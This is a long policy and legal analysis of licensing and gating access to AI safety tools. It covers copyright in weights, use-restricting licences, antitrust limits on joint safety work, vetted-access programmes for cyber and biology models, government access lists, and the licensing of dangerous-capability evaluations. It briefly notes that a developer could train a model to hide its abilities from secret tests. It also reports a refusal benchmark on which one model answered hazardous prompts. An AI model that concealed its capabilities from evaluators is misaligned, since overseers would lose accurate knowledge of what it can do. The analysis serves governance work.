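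In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) reaches the same conclusion about weights from the rule that copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system itself. An appeals court applied the rule to software in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), holding that copyright did not protect a spreadsheet's menu commands because people used them to operate the program. McCabe regards weights as internal states that let a model make predictions, and which are influenced by training data but can't be read as expression. By this reasoning, copyright would not cover weights even if an engineer had chosen every number by hand.

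But copyright also protects source code, which is functional too. A developer could compare safety-tuned weights to an anthology, whose editor owns a copyright in the selection of pieces, because people decided which requests the model should refuse, wrote sample answers and kept the version they judged best. A court that accepted the comparison would probably protect the weights only against close copying, which would include reposting the file unchanged. No court appears to have decided the question as of December 2026.

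A doubtful right can still have practical effects. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which removed a program for downloading the files. Copies kept circulating on file-sharing networks, which had no host to receive a notice.

Copyright protects an evaluation more securely, because people write its questions and code. It is less clear whether copyright would stop a developer from training a model on the questions, and the rulings McCabe describes differ. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (both 2025), judges in California held that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. A Delaware judge rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the developer of a legal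 research tool had used a competitor's summaries of points of law. An appeal was pending when McCabe wrote.

The *Kadrey* decision rested on a lack of evidence that training had harmed the market for the books. The owner of an evaluation could offer better evidence, since a test loses much of its value once models have trained on it. But a court might count only sales lost to a substitute as market harm, and a trained model does not replace the test. The owner would be wise to forbid training by contract as well, as SecureBio does.

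### What a contract can do on its own

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about telephone listings, is a useful precedent for tiered access to material that nobody owns. ProCD compiled listings from more than 3,000 directories and sold them on disc, charging businesses more than private users, much as a drug company charges rich countries more than poor ones. Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and resold the data online. The appeals court enforced the licence that came in the box, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas a copyright applies to everyone. The court added that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy of the data in the street. Similarly, if a university posted an evaluation online in breach of its contract, that contract would not bind the people who downloaded it.

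It is easy to get direct users to agree to terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree", although very few people read them. The overwhelming majority of the terms in the sample also let the provider change them at any time. Such a clause would let the owner of a safety tool close a security gap quickly, but a government laboratory could not plan a year of testing if the owner might change the terms next month to ban it from publishing results. A licence for safety tools should fix the terms for a stated period and allow only urgent security changes during that time.

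Even a clear breach may bring the owner little money. Courts usually award contract damages for financial loss, and an owner that gives its test away has few lost sales to show. Suppose a university leaks an evaluation that cost $400,000 to write and that the owner licensed for free. The owner could claim the cost of a replacement, but the university might reply that the old questions still have some use. The contract can set damages in advance, though US courts refuse to enforce an amount that works as a penalty. A court order to stop sharing the file would help the owner more, but only if it came before the file spread.

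Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is too similar to a copyright claim, which lawyers call preemption. The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it varied the apostrophes in some songs to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued Google for breaching its terms of use. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because a promise not to copy was too close to copyright. Marked copies of an AI evaluation might likewise reveal who leaked the questions without giving the owner a valid claim.

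A more recent ruling favours contract claims. Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* describes a 2025 lawsuit in which Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping Reddit users' posts to train Claude. The claims include breach of contract, unfair competition and interference with Reddit's computers. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which only a federal court can hear. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and returned the case to a California state court. The ruling does not establish that Anthropic broke a contract, and courts elsewhere may still follow the Genius decision.

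A safety licence should therefore require more than a promise not to copy. Copyright law has no equivalent of a duty to keep questions on named machines, report leaks or admit an inspector, so a court has less reason to treat a claim for breach of such a duty as a copyright claim.

The purpose of a restriction may matter too. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce clauses that hinder competitors than clauses against harmful use. McCabe wants judges to hesitate before enforcing contracts that give a vendor exclusive control over what its system has learned, because copyright law deliberately leaves such learning unowned. In a safety filter's licence, a ban on weapons work would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on building a rival filter.

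The parties to a licence can still disagree about what it allows. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its data to the legal AI company Alexi and later accused it of going beyond the permitted use. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it using the data for its generative AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other things. If a licence allowed an evaluation to be used for "research", a developer that had trained a model on it could make a similar argument, so the licence should list training, testing and publication separately.

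### Trade secrets while a tool stays unpublished

Trade secret law can apply to some people who never signed a contract. If a laboratory employee sold private test questions to a developer who knew they were confidential, the owner could sue the developer as well as the employee. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the questions secret, which could include confidentiality agreements, access lists and passwords.

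A pool could share an evaluation with fifty laboratories and keep it legally secret if all fifty accepted and followed these precautions, but one careless upload could end the protection for the whole pool.

Trade secret rights have more practical value when the owner hosts the tool. Someone who sends a model to be tested and receives only a score never sees the questions. Unless a contract forbids it, trade secret law allows reverse engineering, so anyone who holds the files of an interpretability tool may take it apart to learn how it works. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime. A licence should state this protection plainly, or testers may think their confidentiality agreement forbids such reports.

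### Licences that restrict what users do

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone copy and adapt a model on condition that they avoid a list of harmful uses. The one the BigScience project used in 2022 for its language model BLOOM has 13 restrictions, including bans on spreading false information to harm others and on giving medical advice. Anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must put the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user. The licence also treats a model trained to imitate BLOOM's outputs as a derivative.

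Meta's licence for its Llama models refers to a separate acceptable use policy, which prohibits military applications and help with weapons, among other things. People who redistribute Llama must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, but this term affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals and does nothing for safety.

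If a user breaks one of these restrictions, the owner's remedy depends partly on how the restriction relates to copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had taken free software for model railways and removed the authors' names. An appeals court held that giving credit could be a condition of permission to copy, so the software's owner could sue for infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players had used automated programs in an online game. The court held that they had broken a promise but not infringed copyright, because the ban on such programs had no link to the exclusive rights of a copyright owner.

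Most behavioural restrictions look more like the ban in the game. A person who asks BLOOM for medical advice uses the model in a forbidden way but doesn't distribute or adapt it. So even if courts decided that copyright protects weights, the owner might have only a contract claim against that person.

There is good evidence that developers adopt these licences, but little that users obey them. McDuff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them by the end of 2023. They recommended standard wording because the many variations could confuse users. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of cases they traced from a model to an application. Neither study measured how often people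 use models for forbidden purposes, since much of that happens on private computers.

In November 2024, Reuters reported, citing published papers, that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, an apparent violation of Meta's terms. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back. Days later, it announced that it would allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sought damages or a court order.

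These restrictions can also deter safety researchers. A tester who prompts a model for disinformation, to see how easily it produces it, may breach the licence. Henderson and Lemley cite this as one reason not to enforce such terms, and would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. An owner who wants testers to use a tool could add a research exception, limited to people who store the harmful outputs safely.

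### The Shared AI License Foundation

SAIL has a firmer legal basis than these licences because its members license patents to one another. The patents concern foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Without SAIL, its nine members would need 36 separate agreements, one for every pair. The annual fee is also much less than the usual cost of defending a patent lawsuit.

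SAIL covers only patents, so membership gives no right to another company's code or private tests. A university outside SAIL that writes its own version of a patented method gets no protection.

The terms that CMS describes do not require members to test their models or share safety tools, so a member that closed its safety team would keep its patent licence. SAIL could in theory make safety testing a condition of membership, and a company that skipped it would lose access to the shared patents. But companies joined to avoid lawsuits, and some might leave if the conditions became demanding. The condition would also have no effect on a company outside SAIL unless members were prepared to sue it.

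### Two proposals for using intellectual property

Under Schmit, Doerr and Wagner's scheme, *Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement*, developers would release models or datasets under a copyleft licence with ethical restrictions. Copyleft licences, which come from free software, pass their terms to everyone who builds on the work. The owners would then assign their enforcement rights to one trusted body, which would look for violations and take offenders to court.

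The proposal to assign owners' rights to a public-interest body addresses a weakness in open licences, which is that a volunteer who finds a company misusing a model is unlikely to spend years in court over it. Patent trolls have shown that a specialist can make legal threats credible by bringing many cases, and a public-interest body could do the same. However, owners can't assign rights they don't have. The body would have claims over code, written test questions and patented methods even against people who never agreed to the licence. For weights, it might have only contract claims, and many of the people who used the weights in ways the terms forbid would never have agreed to those terms.

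Vendrov and Kozak proposed a "viral" licence that includes audits and pre-release checks. They modelled it on the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. Companies accept the GPL largely because Linux and other programs that use it are too useful to give up. A viral safety licence would need to cover code that is just as hard to replace.

Critics of such licences can point to Google, which forbids its staff to use software under the Affero GPL, a strict copyleft licence that also applies when a company offers the software as an online service. Careless developers might avoid code that carries safety duties, leaving only careful ones to bear the added costs. Supporters can reply that a company has good reason to comply when that costs less than replacing the code, for example if an audit costs $100,000 and a replacement $1 million. But copyright does not stop a company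 from writing new code for the same idea, and AI coding tools have made that much cheaper.

The safety licence also conflicts with free software. The GPL forbids anyone who passes on GPL code from adding further restrictions, so a developer generally could not distribute a program that combined GPL code with code under the safety licence. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, opposes limits on how people may run a program, even limits meant to do good.

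### Competition law and shared safety work

AI companies that agree with each other on licence terms may break competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals almost automatically, including those to fix prices, limit output or divide customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

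Licensing terms borrowed from global health can be unlawful when competitors agree on them. Roche may divide the world into territories for its own drug, but two rivals are not allowed to agree that one will supply governments and the other universities. A pool can lower the total price of tools that users need together, as it can with patents, but it can also raise the price of tools that compete. If two laboratories sold rival biology tests for $10,000 each and then offered them only as a $30,000 bundle, a customer who needed one test would pay three times as much.

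Safety work also gives competitors reasons to exchange sensitive information. Discussing test results could reveal what an unreleased model can do and when it will launch. If companies then agreed to hold back any model that failed a shared test, customers could call that an agreement to limit output.

Pool members take a risk when they jointly decide whom to refuse, even if their stated reason is safety. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive from a maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee that interpreted the society's safety code. The executive helped produce a letter implying that a rival's device was unsafe, and the company's sales staff used the letter against the rival. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI pool could also be held liable if a member's employee helped reject a competitor's application on false security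 grounds.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 has made these risks more immediate. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown*, the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and damages of three times the proven loss.

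The plaintiffs have no internal documents and rely on what executives said in public. Stan (2026) sets out the sequence in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

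A licence for a shared test is easier to defend than an agreement on the pace of development, because companies still compete over when to release and how fast to improve if each decides alone what to do with its result.

### Exemptions, guidance and the design of a pool

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request, apparently suspecting that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the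 AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

The antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted also mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously and gives no count, so it is a better guide to their arguments than to how many hold each view. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. A respondent who preferred guidance to an exemption noted that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw as technology changes.

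The same respondent doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. AI companies would have a better defence if they showed that a shared test improved their products or avoided duplicated work than if they argued that competition itself was unsafe.

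Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. One route is a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan. In July 2020 the department cleared six drug companies to exchange limited information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibodies, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices. An AI pool could describe its licence, admission rules and information barriers in a similar request. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, though it might help the pool defend itself.

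Another route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Joint research ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages, so a proven loss of $10 million would cost them $10 million instead of $30 million, plus legal costs. Courts must also judge them under the rule of reason. The Act doesn't protect agreements on prices or most exchanges of marketing information, and a pool that mainly licensed finished tools might not count as a research venture.

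Patent pools offer a model for the remaining safeguards. In 1997 the Department of Justice said it did not intend to challenge a pool for the MPEG-2 video standard. An independent expert chose which patents were essential, and every owner could still license its patents separately. An AI pool could likewise let owners license their tools outside it. Independent staff could set the pool's fees and keep each developer's results from its rivals.

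Those staff should also decide whom to admit, using published criteria, and applicants should have a right of appeal. But the staff could not always show a rejected applicant the evidence, which might include a confidential warning from a government. An outside reviewer with permission to see it would have to check that the refusal was made for security reasons and not simply to protect a member from competition.

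## Vetted access to hosted AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI already let some customers use model functions that they block for everyone else. These customers reach the models over the internet and never hold the weights, so the companies don't have to rely on copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can close the account. These programmes mostly cover general-purpose models, but the operator of a pool of AI safety tools would have to check applicants in much the same way.

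### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs its Claude models with filters that block requests likely to help someone attack computers. These filters also hinder people who defend computers. A security tester who finds a flaw may need to prove it is real by writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), people who do this kind of work can apply for weaker filters. The programme had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

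| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

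An administrator applies once for the whole organisation and gives its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

The higher tiers require more evidence. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own test team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, the applicant must explain what work it cannot do in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews the application with the US government.

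Applicants also state that they have certain security controls. Red Team applicants, for example, must run background checks and use devices their organisation controls. Like the baloxavir manufacturers' declarations about sanctions, these statements depend partly on the applicant's honesty. Anthropic can enforce some of the technical controls itself, because access stays off until the customer's account settings meet them.

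Once Anthropic approves an organisation, its administrator chooses which staff get access. Anthropic retains data on how members use the models so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. It also blocks any request with a stated malicious purpose.

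By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems. A firm that wants to test a client's systems needs separate approval, usually for a service in which its own staff run Claude and the client receives only the finished results. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a repair for a flaw. Orchid's licence similarly lets it sell finished vials of cefiderocol but not the active ingredient.

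Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm who the organisation is, or if it fears that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government will compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. If Anthropic sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

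### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The partners included Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, many of them suppliers to sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It did not name the new organisations.

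By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. These results show that a company can get useful work out of a restricted model without releasing it. But they provide little evidence about the quality of the vetting, because most early partners were large, well-known organisations that would pass almost any check. Glasswing's members are now moving into the Specialized tier and don't need fresh approval for the current models.

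OpenAI launched a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. OpenAI has also run a partner scheme much like Glasswing, called Daybreak, for its cyber model.

For biology, OpenAI separates access to its general models from access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. Organisations that want fewer restrictions on the general models must describe themselves and their proposed uses, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for developers who build defences against outbreaks. OpenAI pays for their use of GPT-Rosalind and helps them get started. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders for dangerous designs. OpenAI also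 gave access to selected US and allied government bodies and to the vaccine funder CEPI.

Free access makes Rosalind Biodefense more like a global health programme than Anthropic's cyber scheme is. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applications from anywhere in the world. However, OpenAI's announcement does not define a "qualified" applicant, whereas Anthropic publishes long lists of acceptable evidence. A new laboratory in Ghana could work out from Anthropic's lists what it lacked, but it would have to guess what OpenAI requires.

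### Matching the tool's risk to the user

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological AI tools is based on both how dangerous the tool is and how legitimate the user is. Carter and Butchello set different requirements for downloading a tool and for using a hosted version.

| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Open to all | Open to all |
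| 2 | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Verified affiliation | Open to all |
| 3 | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Verified affiliation and a reason | Verified affiliation |
| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Verified affiliation and a specific project | Verified affiliation and a reason |

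Suppose a researcher at a university in Ghana wants to use the gene-therapy tool. For the hosted version, an institutional email address and a quick check of the university would usually be enough. To download the model, the researcher would also have to show a government ID or join a video call, and give evidence of ties to the scientific community, such as publications. For a level 4 download, the developer would examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knew about the project.

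Under the framework, users could share a downloaded level 2 tool only with other verified users, and could not share level 3 or 4 tools at all. For these higher levels, Carter and Butchello suggest a signed agreement instead of a click-through one. They found that no standard licence for biological AI tools exists, so each developer has to pay for its own legal advice.

NTI has not yet shown that the framework works in practice. After publishing it, NTI planned to define the risk levels more precisely and build a demonstration platform with partners. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) write that they knew of no published implementation of NTI's recommended safeguards before their own. Their software checks plans for editing the human genome. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but these all came from three templates. A related classifier caught 72% of harmless stand-ins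 for toxins (uncertainty range 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of safe sequences. The operator decides how to verify users, so the software can supplement that verification but not replace it.

### Weaknesses of user checks

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A scientist at an approved laboratory could lend a password to a colleague, or a thief could steal it. Anthropic's shorter-lived login keys and stronger sign-in rules make theft harder, but they don't stop a member from running a query for a friend. The host can look for unusual patterns, such as an account that suddenly sends ten times as many requests as before.

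Intent is harder to check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a job, publications and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and would probably have passed every check in NTI's framework. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that access decisions depend on the good-faith judgement of the people who make them.

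*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that companies rely on research institutions, which already vet their staff through hiring, training and safety reviews, instead of trying to infer intent from how someone uses a model. This suits biology because most designs are useless until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution. It suits AI evaluations less well because a person with a rented computer can run many of them at home.

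Some universities would investigate a warning about a researcher within a day, while others have nobody responsible for doing so. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that legitimacy checks tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted people rather than automated systems to make the decisions. But flexible criteria take longer to apply and leave more room for prejudice, and small developers with high staff turnover already struggle to run simple checks.

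Because malicious applicants are rare, even a fairly accurate check turns away far more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them mean harm. A check that caught seven of the ten and wrongly refused 5% of the others would turn away about 500 legitimate users and still admit three dangerous ones. Refusing that many legitimate users may be worthwhile for a tool that could help start a pandemic, but it would not be for a text filter.

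### The US government's list

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. Developers can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licensing system.

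The government imposed restrictions before that system was ready. Later in June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only government-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the government later lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to extra safeguards against misuse of Fable 5.

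In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this answer with the June restrictions. Those restrictions had just blocked two products from one company, which gave it a strong reason to take part.

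Officials finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership of the trusted-partner programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

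Officials may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to hide its abilities, but those reasons don't justify keeping the admission criteria secret. A hospital that wants early access to protect its computers can't prepare evidence for rules it has never seen, while a company with contacts in Washington can ask. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

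### Choosing a gatekeeper

A pool of AI safety tools could leave admissions to the companies that own the tools, to a government or to an independent body.

| | Company | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the tool and sees how people use it | Has secret intelligence about threats | Has to hire experts and obtain information from the other two |
| Conflict of interest | May favour customers and refuse rivals or critics | May favour political allies and domestic firms | May depend on its funders |
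| Appeal | Usually only to the company itself | Possible in court, but hard if the reasons are secret | Can build an appeal into its rules |
| Speed | Days or weeks for most cases | Unpredictable | Depends on its staff and budget |

Companies have the best record on speed. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days, although high demand has delayed its Red Team reviews. But a company could refuse one of its critics and cite security, and nobody outside the company could check whether that was the real reason.

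A government may know things that a company cannot find out, for example that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. It can also punish people who lie. The June restrictions show the drawbacks. Stanford's Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed there was a factual basis for the action that led Anthropic to shut down Fable. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one without a law or a process. The executive order expressly creates no rights that a rejected company could enforce against the government.

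Politics could also affect the choice of partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government's technical experts may not be well protected from such pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, as of November, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

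Toh and Jain propose that an independent body define the levels of access and decide who gets them. They consider decisions by developers fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and crude. They suggest national AI safety institutes for the role, with an international standards body publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the rules that let computers communicate. But most national institutes are part of a government. A White House that can direct its own testing centre could also influence whom the centre admits, and other countries might not accept the centre's decisions.

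A pool would do better to divide the work. The owner or host could verify identities and monitor use, because it controls the accounts. An independent body could set the criteria and handle disputes. Governments could warn that body about particular applicants within a fixed period, such as ten working days, after which the application would go ahead.

This division would be too expensive for low-risk tools. If each review took two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, 5,000 applications would cost $600,000. A pool could automatically approve applicants for a simple filter and reserve staff review for hazardous evaluations.

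### Who is left out

Under Anthropic's rules, independent researchers can get Defense Access on a paid plan, but they cannot apply for the tier that covers break-in tests and exploits, however skilled they are. A newly founded testing firm may have to wait a year. Limiting the tier to organisations is sensible because they are easier to hold responsible than individuals, but it excludes people who find flaws in their spare time. A pool could let a university or professional society sponsor such a researcher and share responsibility for misuse.

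Fear can also keep people from applying. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves in case their research interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government. An independent host could promise not to share applicants' identities with governments without a court order, though this would make it harder to check applicants against government warnings.

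The June ban on foreign nationals was much broader and would have shut out even a French security engineer who had worked for an American hospital for ten years. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. An American pool would therefore need legal advice on its own foreign staff as well as its foreign users.

Allied governments face uncertainty too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them.

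On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' access to them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

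If the final rules keep this distinction, a Chinese developer could probably let a laboratory in Kenya use a restricted safety tool on servers in China, but might need permission to install it on servers in Kenya. Hosting would then be legally easier as well as safer. A filter that anyone can already download, such as Qwen3Guard, should fall under the exemption.

Poorer countries would need help paying for hosted models as well as permission to use them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to spread the gains from AI: sharing resources such as computing power and data, giving access to AI systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. OpenAI's sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind gives organisations a model they might not be able to afford. Anthropic's fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source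 security is similar, though neither company designed its programme specifically for poorer countries.

A pool could adapt the influenza framework, under which vaccine makers reserve part of their output for the WHO. For example, a host with capacity for 1,000 evaluation runs a month could reserve 100 free runs for laboratories in low- and middle-income countries. The host could also pay a regional body to vet applicants, since a reviewer in Nairobi is more likely than one in San Francisco to know whether a small Kenyan institute is genuine.

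Hosted access would still leave these laboratories dependent on the host and its government. A Ugandan manufacturer that has learned to make baloxavir can keep producing it during a dispute between governments, at least while its ingredients last. A Ugandan laboratory that relied on an American host could suddenly lose the ability to run its evaluations, as Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. A second host in another country would reduce that risk, but the owner would have to trust that host with the files, and an export control might forbid the transfer.

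## Licensing dangerous-capability evaluations

To run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a laboratory usually needs the test owner's permission to use the questions and, unless the model's weights are public, the developer's permission to examine the model. The test owner worries that the questions will leak, while the developer worries about its trade secrets and about what a tester might publish. One licence could cover both permissions, but it would need different terms for different parts of the evaluation.

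### The parts of an evaluation

| Part | What it contains | Main risk if anyone can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A description of what the test measures and how | Usually low, though a detailed one could help someone write a similar test |
| Questions and answers | The tasks, correct answers and marking rules | They may teach hazardous skills or end up in training data |
| Scoring software | Programs that put the questions to a model and mark its answers | Low for general software; automatic marking of hazardous tasks could help train a dangerous model |
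| Results | Scores, and the model's full answers | The answers may contain dangerous instructions |
| Access to the model | An account, a version without refusals, or the weights | Misuse of the model, or theft of trade secrets |

The answers a model gives during an evaluation can be too hazardous to publish even when its score is safe to release. For example, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, *BioTIER*, contains 398 prompts that a model should not answer for the general public. SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the time, so its run produced about 3,750 answers that it should have withheld.

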